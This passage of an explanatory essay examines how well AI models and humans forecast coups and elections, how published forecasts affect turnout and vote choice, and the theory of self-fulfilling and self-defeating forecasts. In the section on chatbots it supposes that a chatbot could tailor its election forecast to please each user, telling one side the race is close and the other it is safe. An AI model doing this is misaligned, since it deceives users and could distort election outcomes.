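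For someone who just wants a good forecast, a price copied from a busy market is useful. But no market covers most questions about coups in small countries. ForecastBench runs some basic models both with and without the market price. On its index, where always answering 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100, they scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. These models lack the research tools of the tournament entries, so 51.5 is not the best AI can do without a market price. Still, the gap shows that a model's score on market questions would be a misleading estimate of its score on questions without a market.

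Copying an existing forecast also loses information the model could have added. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, gave 4,974 past questions to four open-weight models, two of them from 2024, without letting them search. The best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than that of the existing forecast from a market, crowd or statistical model. Yet mixing the models' forecasts into the existing one improved it by 3.35%, because the models made partly different mistakes. When the models saw the existing forecast first, they could add only about half as much. A model whose forecast will be combined with a market price should therefore make its estimate before seeing the price.

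The third objection, leakage, applies to tests on past events. A model's training data may include the outcome, in which case a correct "forecast" is only recall. A search tool can cause the same problem by returning an article written afterwards. Instructing the model to ignore the outcome doesn't reliably work. Tiwari and colleagues reduced the risk by using only questions dated at least 31 days after each model's stated knowledge cutoff, though they say they can't prove that no information got through. ForecastBench and FutureEval collect forecasts before the outcome exists, so leakage can't explain their results.

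### Elections, wars and the 2026 midterms

FutureEval's headline scores combine questions about politics with questions about petrol prices and aircraft deliveries. There is less evidence on political questions alone, and none of it is as rigorous.

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest that people and bots enter as individuals. In spring 2026 it had about fifty questions, including who would win Nepal's election and whether the United States would attack Iran. Humans came first and second, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, partway through the summer cup, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. De Neufville now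 thinks they are close, but describes these results as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. Fifty questions also leave a lot to luck, and only two of the humans in the spring top ten were in the top ten partway through the summer.

These contests do show where bots have an advantage in politics. For one cup question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board. Few human forecasters could do that, and even fewer would take the time for a single question.

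War is the closest subject to coups that researchers have studied with current models. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested models on the Middle East conflict that began in late February 2026, after the models' training had ended. They chose 11 moments in the first days of the conflict and asked three to five questions at each, 42 in all, giving the models only the news available by then. The models were more reliable on economic and logistical matters than on political situations with many actors, where they had to interpret signals and unstable leadership. They first expected the fighting to be contained quickly, then moved away from this view as the war went on. Li and colleagues didn't design the study as a forecasting benchmark, and one conflict is a small sample. Still, the models were weaker in the kind of situation a coup involves, where the outcome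 depends on a few people's secret intentions and on what each expects the others to do.

The scores published so far for forecasts of the US midterm elections of November 2026 mostly leave out AI, although the elections should have been a good test. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) compared eight forecasters and the prediction markets but included no AI system. Democrats won both the House and the Senate. On the eve of the vote, the statistical models gave them between an 84% and a 98% chance of winning the House, and the markets Polymarket and Kalshi gave them about 94%. For the Senate, estimates ranged from about 50% at *The Economist* to 82% at Silver Bulletin, with the markets at about 76%.

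Morris runs FiftyPlusOne, the site that ranked first for its House forecasts, but *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (Morris, 2026) reports that the newspaper's own scoring also put it first. A single election is weak evidence for any such ranking. The polls had understated the Democrats, so the forecasters who leaned furthest towards them were likely to score well, whether through skill or luck.

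Human superforecasters did slightly better than Polymarket. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives them an average Brier score of 0.086 across 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket. Those scores assume the Democrat won Alaska, which was still too close to call at the time. If the Republican won, they become 0.108 and 0.130. The two disagreed about the favourite only in Iowa, where the Democrat won after superforecasters gave her party a 52% chance and Polymarket gave it 43%.

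The closest thing to a test of chatbots was an informal one in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*. Two weeks before the vote, Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to read the polls, the betting markets and Wheeler's own model and then name the winners. All ten correctly predicted that the Democrats would win both chambers. Without that material, six predicted that the Republicans would keep the Senate. Wheeler asked for winners, not probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score, but the test suggests that a chatbot's election forecast depends heavily on whether it looks up current evidence.

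Better evidence should come from Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which compares forecasts from political experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems. The group, which monitors American democracy, published the forecasts and the AI systems' reasoning in advance, so anyone can score the forecasts as the questions resolve.

### Whether AI will pull ahead

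The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple tools. They argue that these events depend heavily on chance, and that skilled people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict.

So far the prediction has held. No test has shown AI clearly beating a trained team, on elections or on political questions generally. But the 2026 results would look the same if AI were improving steadily and happened to be passing the human level now. Astral Codex Ten, which quotes the prediction, expects another year or two of results to settle which explanation is right.

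FutureEval may need more questions to show whether bots or professionals forecast better. The 95% confidence interval for its spring result ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. If results vary as much between questions in future, Metaculus would need about 500 shared questions, instead of 99, to have a good chance of detecting a true lead of two points. Which side is better matters little for deciding whether a chatbot should answer, because a forecast as good as a professional team's is already better than almost anything else an ordinary user could get.

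### Why forecasts of coups and deaths are hard to check

None of these tests shows whether a model's 1% chance of a coup should have been 2%. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance to many cases where the true chance is 2%. A tester needs about 800 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the error, using a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The tester would then expect 16 coups instead of 8, but 12 could easily happen at either rate. Detecting the error when a model gives 70% and the true chance is 80% takes only about 120 forecasts.

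Even with a forecast for every country, collecting 800 one-year forecasts would take more than four years. In practice it would take much longer, because most countries' true chances are neither 1% nor 2%, and coups are not independent, since a success in one country may encourage officers in another. Leaders' deaths are closer to independent, but a tester would still have to wait years for enough of them.

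This kind of mistake barely changes the Brier score. Forecasting 1% when the true probability is 2% worsens the score by an average of (0.02 − 0.01)², or 0.0001. The gap between superforecasters and Polymarket in the Senate races was 150 times as large. A model could therefore be wrong by a factor of two on every coup question with almost no effect on its leaderboard score. The logarithmic score that Metaculus uses is more sensitive. The same error lowers it by about 0.4 points per question on average, which is more than the professionals' lead over the bots in the summer. But a tester still needs hundreds of questions to distinguish the error from bad luck.

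Larger errors are easier to find. If a model gives 2% when the true chance is 9%, about 60 independent forecasts are enough to detect the error. Testers can also check whether coups happen mainly in the countries the model rated most likely to have them, and they can score forecasts of attempts as well as successes. Most of the estimate for a leader's death comes from a life table based on a very large number of deaths, so the starting figure is sound even if nobody can check the model's adjustments. Coups have no equivalent, and a user who gets a figure of 1% or 2% should treat it as "low" and not rely on the difference between the two.

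### Who gains from a forecast, and when to act on it

Forecasts are most useful to people who can prepare. An aid agency can move supplies before roads close, an embassy can send families home, a business can delay a shipment or buy insurance, and residents can arrange to stay with relatives outside the capital. Astral Codex Ten estimates that hiring human superforecasters for a single question costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so an $8 forecast mostly helps people who couldn't have afforded one before.

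A simple rule tells them when to act. Let C be the cost of preparing and L the loss that preparation would avoid if the event happened. Someone who prepares pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't prepare loses L with probability p, or pL on average. Preparing is therefore worthwhile when pL is greater than C, which means when

p > C ÷ L

An aid agency works in the invented country whose president dismissed the head of the army, which raised the chance of a coup attempt from 2% to about 9%. Moving its stores out of the capital would cost $50,000 and would save $1 million if there were an attempt, so the agency should move them if the chance is above 5%. The move would save an average of $20,000 at 2% and about $90,000 at 9%, so it is worth making only after the dismissal. In 100 situations with a 9% chance, the agency would spend $5 million and avoid losses of about $9 million, even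 though about 91 of the moves would prove unnecessary.

The same forecast is worth nothing to someone whose decision it doesn't change. A resident who can store a week's food for very little might have a threshold of 1%, and should store the food at either probability. A company that would have to close a profitable factory might have a threshold of 30%, so it should stay open in both cases. The same is true of election forecasts, though the thresholds are usually higher. An exporter who would face a new tariff if one candidate won might have reason to ship early only if that candidate's chance was above 40%.

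The rule also shows how much undetectable errors would matter. If a model gives a probability of 1% and the true probability is 2%, only people with thresholds between those figures make the wrong choice, and they lose on average at most 1% of the avoidable loss by doing so. For the aid agency, that is at most $10,000. The error could still be serious when lives are at stake, but people facing a loss that bad have reason to prepare at very low probabilities anyway. The rule is for people who care only about the average result, so a family that could never recover from the loss should act at a lower probability than C ÷ L.

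A probability alone is often not enough to act on. De Neufville argues that decision makers also need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so, and that gathering human forecasters to work through the alternatives is usually too slow and expensive. The embassy can ask a model how the 9% would change if the dismissed general left the country, or which units would have to move first, and then watch for those signs.

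How much a model's forecast adds depends on what other forecasts its user can already find. Anyone following the midterms had free forecasts from several statistical models and two large markets, so a chatbot's forecast added little. Tiwari and colleagues found that models made larger corrections to existing forecasts when fewer people had taken part in the market or crowd. This suggests that models should help most with questions that almost nobody else is forecasting, such as whether a small country will have a coup, but their accuracy on those questions is also the hardest to check.

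## How published polls and forecasts affect voters

An election forecast may change the result because voters can read it before they vote, whereas an aid agency that moves its supplies after reading a coup forecast doesn't change the chance of a coup. An election forecast could change what voters believe about the race, whether they vote and whom they vote for. Researchers have to measure these effects separately, because someone can become much surer that a candidate will win and still vote as planned.

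The main worry about turnout is demobilisation, which here means people staying at home because they think the result is settled. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, in *Projecting Confidence* (2020), explain it with a standard formula from political science. A person votes if

P × B + D > C

where P is the chance, as that person sees it, of casting the decisive vote, B is the benefit if their side wins, D is the satisfaction of doing a civic duty, and C is the cost of voting, such as an hour in a queue. A forecast that makes the race look one-sided lowers P. If someone's sense of duty already outweighs the cost, this makes no difference, so a forecast should mainly affect people who were close to not voting anyway.

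The probability P that one vote decides a national election is almost zero, so a voter who calculated it wouldn't care if a forecast made it smaller. Westwood and colleagues think voters rely on a rough idea of whether their vote might matter rather than calculating P, and that a forecast can change that idea.

### What people understand by an 87% chance

In their first experiment, Westwood and colleagues gave 4,151 members of a Pew survey panel a description of an invented Senate race between candidate A, who agreed with the participant on most issues, and candidate B, who didn't. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to see A's projected share of the vote, A's probability of winning, or both. The shares ranged from 45% to 55%, and the matching probabilities from 13% to 87%. The table gives the average answers at the top of these ranges.

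| What participants saw | Share of the vote they expected for A | Chance of winning they gave A |
|---|---|---|
| A projected to get 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| A has an 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the probability expected a landslide. Across all the projections, they were also about 7 points more certain about who would win, on a scale from 0 to 100, and this difference was larger when candidate A was ahead.

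Some of them confused the probability of winning with the vote share. Among people who saw only a probability, 8.6% estimated A's vote share to be within one point of that probability. Of those who saw a vote share, 0.6% made the reverse error. Showing both numbers reduced the first error to 2.1%, but people who saw both judged A's chance of winning less accurately than people who saw only the probability.

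Westwood and colleagues posted an early version of the paper in February 2018, and the hosts of FiveThirtyEight's politics podcast criticised it the same day. They mainly objected that the experiment seemed to contradict the paper's headline. As the table shows, everyone underestimated A's chance of winning, but people who saw the probability underestimated it less, so the probability was better for telling people how likely a candidate is to win.

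In *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper*, Messing accepted this point and replied that the headline was about confusion, and that people can be confused and still end up nearer the right answer. He also cited the statistician Andrew Gelman and the political scientist Julia Azari, who had concluded after the 2016 election that forecasters should report an estimated vote share with a margin of error and drop "speculative win probabilities". Many journalists would call a projected vote share of 52% to 48% a dead heat, even when it means an 84% chance of winning.

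The podcast hosts also asked how a projected 55%, with a margin of error of two points, could be equivalent to an 87% chance. The calculation in Messing's reply bases the probability on a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, which is the spread between individual polls. For the margin of error, it divides that spread by the square root of 20, the number of polls, to get a standard deviation of about one point. With the smaller standard deviation, a candidate on 55% is five standard deviations above a tie and almost certain to win. So for participants who saw a margin of error, the two displays were not equivalent.

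This probably doesn't undermine the main finding. Half of the people who saw a vote share saw no margin of error, and their answers were similar. A standard deviation of 4.5 points is also realistic, because it is close to the actual error of a single state poll. Uncertainty about polling also can't explain why people who saw an 87% chance of winning expected A to get 64.6% of the vote. Those figures are consistent only if the standard deviation is about 13 points, far more than the error of polls taken even 200 days before an election.

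Despite the dispute, the evidence still supports the finding that people shown a win probability expect a bigger victory than people shown a vote share, and are surer of it. They also judge the favourite's chances more accurately. The first experiment provides almost no evidence about turnout, because about 93% of participants said they would vote whatever they had seen.

### The voting game

People can say they will vote without giving anything up, so Westwood and colleagues ran a second experiment in which voting cost money. They recruited 1,171 people from an online panel and gave each $15 for a five-round game. In each round, participants joined one of two teams and saw a forecast of the result, including their team's share of the vote and its probability of winning. They could then pay $1 to vote, which they were told would improve their team's chances. Participants gained $2 if their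 team won and lost $2 if it didn't.

The forecasts were random numbers, so the researchers could measure their effect directly. When the forecast probability was 20 points from 50% (70% or 30%), voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1). When it was 40 points from 50%, voting fell by 6.9 percentage points. The forecast vote share had no detectable effect on voting.

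A participant who cared only about money should have voted when the chance of casting the decisive vote was above 25%, because a vote cost $1 and the difference between winning and losing was $4. In a group of any size, that happens only when the race is almost exactly even, but voting declined gradually as the forecast probability of winning moved away from 50%. In a follow-up with 238 people, telling them that their group had about 32 members or about 512 made no difference, although a single vote matters much less in the larger group. Participants who scored well on a numeracy test responded to the forecasts the same way as everyone else.

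The result for vote shares is weaker than it looks. Voting fell by an estimated 1.3 percentage points for every 10 points the vote share moved away from an even split, not far from the 1.7 points for probabilities. But the shares only ranged from 40% to 60%, so the estimate is imprecise and compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. Westwood and colleagues did find a significant difference between the two effects on a standardised scale, but every participant saw both numbers. The game shows that people paid attention to the probability when they had both, but it doesn't show how they would have voted if they had seen only a vote share.

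Participants in the study voted less both when their team was very likely to win and when it was very likely to lose, and the researchers found no evidence that the two reactions differed. The study therefore also doesn't show that forecasts hurt the favourite. If supporters of both candidates stay at home at the same rate, turnout falls but each candidate's share of the vote stays the same.

### Whether forecasts hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016

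To argue that forecasts might have changed the 2016 US presidential election, Westwood and colleagues needed evidence that forecasts affected one side more than the other. Forecasters gave Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning, and she lost Michigan by 0.2 points and Wisconsin by 0.8. In the three months before the vote, cable news mentioned election probabilities about 16 times a day, and more often on channels with liberal audiences. On Twitter, people linked to the main forecasts 281,661 times, about ten times as often as to the main collections of polls. People who shared links to the forecasting sites also leaned left.

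More than 30% of Democrats in a large national survey expected the leading candidate to win "by quite a bit", a higher proportion than in other recent elections. In the same series of surveys, which goes back to 1952, people who expected a comfortable win were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to vote than those who expected a close race. The researchers allowed for whether people had voted before, which party they supported and how close the election turned out to be.

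None of this evidence shows that anyone stayed home because they saw a forecast. People who expected an easy win may have been less interested in the election for other reasons, and ordinary polls or friends could have made Democrats confident. Messing said that the data don't conclusively show any effect on turnout in 2016. The data make it plausible that Democrats saw more forecasts, but the size of any effect on the result is unknown.

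### Turnout in real elections

The largest effect in a real election was in France's overseas territories. Until 2005, people in French Polynesia, Guadeloupe, Martinique, French Guiana and Saint Pierre and Miquelon voted on the same Sunday as the mainland, but their time zones were hours behind. At 8 p.m. in Paris, television channels announced projections that were usually within a fraction of a point of the final result. It was still morning in Polynesia and early afternoon in the Caribbean. In 2002, before people in these territories voted, the defeated candidate Lionel Jospin had announced that he was stepping down. The government later moved their vote to Saturday.

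*Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compared France's western overseas territories, which voted after the result was known in 2002 but before it in 2007, with territories further east, which had always voted before. Between those two presidential elections, average turnout rose from 46% to 65% in the western territories and from 55% to 64% in the eastern ones, so the western territories gained about 10 points more. After more careful adjustments, the paper estimated that knowing the result lowered turnout by about 11 points, though estimates ranged from 6 to 18 depending on how earlier trends were treated.

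To check whether something else had raised turnout in the west, they looked at parliamentary elections, where the change of day should have mattered less because the mainland result doesn't decide who becomes the local representative. They found no significant effect. The check isn't very precise (the simplest version gave an increase of 4 points with a standard error of 5), but it makes a general rise in political interest a less likely explanation.

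These voters knew who had won, whereas someone who reads that a candidate has a 90% chance of winning still has a reason to vote. The voting game gives a similar figure, though, if its effect is extended in a straight line to a 100% probability, where voting would fall by 8.5 points. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the highest probability in the game was 90% and paying a dollar is not much like going to a polling station.

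Polls that show a close race can raise turnout. Most people in Geneva vote by post, and the canton counts the envelopes as they arrive. In *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout* (2017), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues used these daily counts to study 52 Swiss national referendums. The last national poll usually came out 11 days before the vote. When it showed a race that was closer by one standard deviation, turnout was 0.4 percentage points higher on each of the next three days. The total increase is about 1.2 points if none of those people would have voted later anyway.

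Campaigns also work harder when a race is close, so it is usually difficult to tell whether voters are responding to the poll or to the campaign. But turnout rose the day after a close poll, while political advertising in newspapers increased only three days after it, which suggests that voters were responding to the poll. Evidence from before and after Switzerland had national polls also suggests this. Before those polls began in 1998, people could judge how close a referendum was only from what they saw around them, which was misleading in places with unusual politics. Turnout in those places didn't depend on how close the national vote was until the polls began, and then it did by about as much as elsewhere.

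American field experiments have mostly failed to find this effect. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed people polls that suggested either a close race or a comfortable one. The polls changed people's beliefs about the race but not whether they voted. A much larger experiment during the 2014 elections for governor also found little relationship between polls and turnout. Yet Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) did find an effect, in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*. In an earlier study by the same team, according to Westwood and colleagues, telephone messages about a close race raised turnout among people who answered. Postcards had no effect, but nobody could tell how many people had read them.

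### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the information people received. French voters learned the result itself, while Americans in the field experiments saw one poll among many. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that the effect of such a poll can fade before election day. Gerber and colleagues measured beliefs two weeks before the vote. By the time people decided whether to vote, both groups may have seen the same news and reached the same view of the race. The experiment would then show no difference in turnout even if beliefs about closeness strongly affect it. Gerber and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on how their polls affected beliefs.

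In the voting game, by contrast, participants knew only the forecast. They had no news coverage, no friends asking whether they had voted and no local races on the same ballot. The formula for turnout suggests that a forecast should have more effect under these conditions, because there was almost no civic duty to outweigh the cost of voting. So the game probably overstates the effect the same forecast would have in a widely discussed national election. It may be a better guide to low-profile contests, where a forecast could be all a voter has heard about the race.

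The effect of a poll on turnout may also depend on how easy it is to vote. Voting by post in Geneva takes a few minutes and a stamp at most, so a poll showing a slightly closer race may be enough to prompt someone who already has a ballot at home. Many Americans have to register, travel and queue, and those who have already decided that this isn't worthwhile may need more than a poll to change their minds.

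If telling people that a race was close had an effect as large as the one in France, the large field experiments with null results would probably have found it. An ordinary forecast in a prominent election seems more likely to change turnout among the people who see it by zero to two percentage points than by ten. This estimate is a judgement based on studies that all differ from this case, and nobody has measured the effect directly.

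### Changing sides

Forecasts may also affect which candidate people choose. A bandwagon effect is a shift of votes towards the candidate reported to be ahead, and an underdog effect is a shift towards the one behind. Either can happen without anyone switching candidates. For example, the leader gains votes if a poll encourages their supporters to turn out and discourages everyone else.

The strongest experimental evidence that polls change voting intentions comes from surveys. In *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behaviour*, Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues (2017) divided 3,011 Danes into five groups. Four groups each read a different version of a realistic but invented newspaper article, in which either the Social Democrats rose or fell by 5 points from about 21%, or the Conservatives rose or fell by 2 points from about 4%. The fifth group read nothing. People who read that a party was gaining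 were more likely to say they would vote for it than people who read that it was losing. When the researchers combined the results for both parties, reading that a party was gaining also increased its support compared with reading no article. Reading that a party was losing had no clear effect.

This was a reaction to momentum, since a party that rises from 4% to 6% is still far from winning. Readers can't tell from a single win probability whether a candidate is gaining unless the text adds a comparison such as "up from 55% last week". The articles also included a graph and comments from a professor, so it isn't clear how much of the effect came from the numbers. The participants stated their intentions just after reading, so we don't know whether the effect would have lasted until an election.

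In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations* (Farjam, 2021), participants voted on how to divide $1,200 between political groups, so their choices had real consequences. Showing them polls increased votes for the most popular option by 7% on average. The additional votes came from both moderately popular and unpopular options.

Evidence from real elections is more mixed. Morton and colleagues concluded that French overseas voters had followed the mainland's choice when they knew the result. But their analysis used only 60 observations, from 12 rounds of voting in five territories, and only four of those rounds took place after the voting day changed. In those four rounds, a candidate who did a point better on the mainland did about four points worse in the western territories, a reversal too large to take literally. The conservative Nicolas Sarkozy led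 on the mainland in 2007 and the Socialist François Hollande led in 2012, so a preference for the left in the territories could alone produce such a pattern. The French result is therefore poor evidence of a bandwagon effect, though it is good evidence about turnout.

Bursztyn and colleagues found the opposite effect in Switzerland. In the published version of their study, close polls increased the losing side's share of the vote. This fits an underdog effect that works through turnout, in which supporters of the trailing side are more likely to vote when they see from a close poll that they still have a chance.

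Tactical voting can look like a bandwagon effect, but it has a different cause. Suppose A is on 40%, B on 38% and C on 22%, and most of C's supporters prefer B to A. If one in ten of C's supporters switched to B, B would take the lead. They would be switching because C can't win, not because B is popular. A probability forecast makes this choice easier to see, because voters who think 22% of the vote sounds respectable may not realise that it gives C less than a 1% chance of winning. Many people would count this as a benefit of forecasting, as it helps voters get a result they prefer. C's party would disagree, especially if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

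### How the display changes the reaction

For *Swaying the Public*, Yang, Cai and colleagues built a website that forecast governors' races in the 2022 US midterms, and tested four ways of showing the same forecast. They recruited 1,327 people in 15 states, and 1,020 of them viewed a forecast before the vote. One display was a single chart of 100 dots, each standing for a possible result. In Georgia's chart, the Republican Brian Kemp won in 73 of them. Another display showed the likely range of each candidate's vote share as a separate bar. The third was a pair of dot charts, and the fourth was an animation of balls dropping through rows of pegs.

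People who saw the two bars gave higher ratings of how likely they were to vote. One of the larger differences was with people who saw the single dot chart, whose ratings were 0.78 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7. Yang and colleagues suggest that showing two overlapping ranges may make a race look closer. They were rightly cautious about design advice. The study measured intentions, not votes, and it first asked about voting after participants had seen a forecast. It can therefore compare displays, but it can't show whether any of them raised or lowered the intention to vote compared with no forecast. The participants were also unusually engaged, with 77% saying afterwards that they had voted, against about 46% of the public.

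Respondents' written comments show why an average effect might be small. In about 29% of the responses before the election, people said they would vote regardless or decide for other reasons. Others described opposite reactions to the same news. Seeing their candidate ahead could discourage people from voting (9%) or encourage them (7%), and seeing their candidate behind could discourage them (6%) or encourage them (9%). If these reactions are real, they would largely cancel out across the electorate.

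Yang and colleagues left out forecasts written only in words, partly because earlier research suggested that people judge chances less well from text than from charts. Chatbots usually answer in text, so the study didn't test the format that matters most here.

### From forecasting websites to chatbots

No published experiment has tested whether a win probability from a chatbot changes turnout. Apparently none has tested the effect of prediction-market prices either. Forecasts seem able to move those prices, at least briefly. On election night in 2018, a fault in FiveThirtyEight's live forecast raised its estimate of the Republicans' chance of keeping the House to 60%, and the price on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%. A chatbot that repeats a market price could therefore pass on another forecaster's mistake. But traders' reactions to a forecast are weak evidence of how voters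 would react.

Some of the earlier findings probably apply to chatbots too. People who confuse an 87% chance with 87% of the vote in a published forecast will presumably do the same when a chatbot gives them the number. Unlike readers of a published forecast, they can ask the chatbot what the number means, but this only helps those who realise they might have misunderstood it.

Researchers have separately tested how well chatbots persuade people when they try to. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show that a conversation with an AI can change what people do as well as what they say. These results don't establish that a forecast would influence people as much, because the AI in these tests was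 making a case, whereas a chatbot that answers a question with a probability has not asked the user to do anything.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot quietly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. A forecast given in passing seems closer to the quiet arguments. But people may defend their opinions about a policy against a chatbot's arguments. Most have no such attachment to their estimate of who is ahead, so a forecast could change it more easily.

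Bursztyn and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if supporters of the losing side in a Swiss referendum had seen a poll one standard deviation closer than the one everyone else saw. The extra turnout on that side would have reversed two of the referendums in their sample. This possibility matters more for chatbots than for websites, because a chatbot could adjust its estimate to please each user, telling one side that the race was close and the other that it was safe.

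A rough calculation suggests how much a forecast could matter today. Suppose a state has a million eligible voters, evenly divided between A and B, and 60% of them vote. Suppose 8% of eligible voters ask a chatbot who will win, matching Pew's figure for Americans who used one for midterm information. If the chatbot gives A a 70% chance and A's supporters respond as strongly as people did in the voting game, about 1,400 of them would stay at home. That is 0.2% of the votes cast, enough to decide only an extremely close race. If half of eligible voters asked a chatbot, A would lose about 8,500 votes, or 1.4%.

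Both figures are probably too high. Pew's figure covers any election information and not only forecasts, the game probably exaggerates the effect, and the calculation assumes that B's supporters don't react. In the game they reacted just as much, which would leave the two candidates level.

AI companies could replace this guesswork with an experiment. They could randomly assign users who ask who will win to receive a probability, a projected vote share or no forecast. With the users' consent, researchers could then check official records to see who voted. If the true effect were as large as the 3.4 points in the voting game, about 3,300 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. To have the same chance of detecting a one-point effect, they would need about 38,000 people per group, and for a half-point effect about 150,000. Few universities could recruit that many people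 who were already asking a chatbot about an election, but the largest AI companies could. The experiment itself might change how many people voted, and the safest way to limit that risk would be to avoid races expected to be close.

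## Forecasts that change the event they predict

If voters react to a forecast, the chance it gives may be wrong by the time they vote. A forecaster can try to allow for this reaction, but the reaction depends on the number published, so each correction requires another. This is usually a small problem for elections, but the reaction to a coup forecast could in theory be so strong that either of two very different forecasts would be correct if published.

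Researchers call a forecast performative if it changes the event it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I promise", does something instead of describing something. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the event more likely and self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less likely.

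### Whether a public forecast can be correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics could never produce reliable economic forecasts. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in *Performative Prediction* (2023), Morgenstern thought that people would act on any forecast with enough authority, and that their actions would make it wrong. He believed this affected all predictions about society, but not predictions about nature.

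Two papers answered him in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections in which polls cause bandwagon or underdog effects. Both papers concluded that, under fairly mild conditions, at least one forecast is still correct after people have reacted to it. Such a forecast is called a fixed point. For the chance that candidate A wins, the argument goes like this:

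1. Let q be the published chance and R(q) be A's actual chance once people have reacted to q. Both lie between 0 and 100%.
2. Suppose the forecaster publishes 0%. A's actual chance can't be below 0%, so the forecast is either correct or too low.
3. Suppose the forecaster publishes 100%. A's actual chance can't be above 100%, so the forecast is either correct or too high.
4. Now raise q gradually from 0 to 100%. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes A's chance jump, the forecast can't go from too low to too high without being exactly right somewhere in between.

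Simon's theorem holds whether voters follow the forecast or do the opposite, but it requires continuity. John Barrow, of the University of Sussex, objected in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that the theorem therefore can't apply to discrete things such as choices. Barrow is right that a vote total moves in steps of one vote, but with millions of voters the steps are tiny, and there is always a forecast that is wrong by no more than the largest jump. The objection is weaker still for probabilities, because a person's chance of voting can change smoothly even though they either vote or don't.

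The chance of an event can jump more sharply when one powerful actor responds to the forecast. Suppose a government arrests suspected plotters whenever the published chance of a coup is above 10%, and the actual chance is 3% with the arrests and 15% without them. Every published forecast up to 10% is then too low and every one above 10% is too high, so no published forecast can be correct.

Even when a fixed point exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster has to know how people will react to the forecast, including how far they will believe it. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that in a more general economic model, a correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. The 1954 papers refute the claim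 that public forecasts must be wrong, but they don't give forecasters a method for finding a correct one.

### A forecast that weakens the favourite

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives a formula for a self-defeating forecast. It represents demobilisation among the favourite's supporters, which makes the race closer. If p is the chance before publication and q is the published forecast, the chance after publication is

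R(q) = w × 50% + (1 − w) × p, where w = 4(q − 0.5)²

The weight w is zero for a forecast of 50% and rises to one for a forecast of 0 or 100%, so a more extreme forecast pulls the race more strongly towards even.

Suppose the forecaster privately gives A an 80% chance. Publishing 80% makes w equal to 0.36, and A's chance falls to 69%. If the forecaster published 69% instead, fewer supporters would stay at home and A's chance would be 76%. Publishing 76% would make it 72%, and publishing 72% would make it 74%. The changes get smaller each time, and the forecast settles at 73.4%, the fixed point. A forecaster who wants the published number to be correct should therefore say about 73%.

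| Published forecast | A's chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.250 |
| 68% | 76% | 0.188 |
| 73% | 73% | 0.195 |
| 80% | 69% | 0.225 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.500 |

The forecaster gets the best Brier score by publishing 68%, although A's chance is then 76%. The forecaster accepts this 8-point error because a more moderate forecast leaves A further ahead, and a race with a clear favourite is easier to predict. The usual guarantee that forecasters do best by stating what they believe holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the event.

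A bandwagon effect does the opposite and moves A's chance towards the forecast. Suppose that chance is 80% before publication, and publication moves it a fifth of the way. Publishing 80% would leave the chance at 80%, so that is the honest forecast. But the forecaster would get a better score on average by publishing 90%, which would raise A's chance to 82%.

Chan made up these formulas to study incentives and didn't fit them to voters' behaviour. Oddly, the first one gives a forecast of 20% exactly the same effect as a forecast of 80%. It also assumes a much stronger reaction than the evidence on turnout supports. Suppose the error in the lead has a standard deviation of 5 points, 8% of eligible voters ask a chatbot, and they respond as strongly as people did in the voting game. Even if only A's supporters react, a forecast of 80% lowers A's chance to about 78%. Misjudging the standard deviation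 by one point would cause a larger error, so most election forecasters can safely ignore the reaction.

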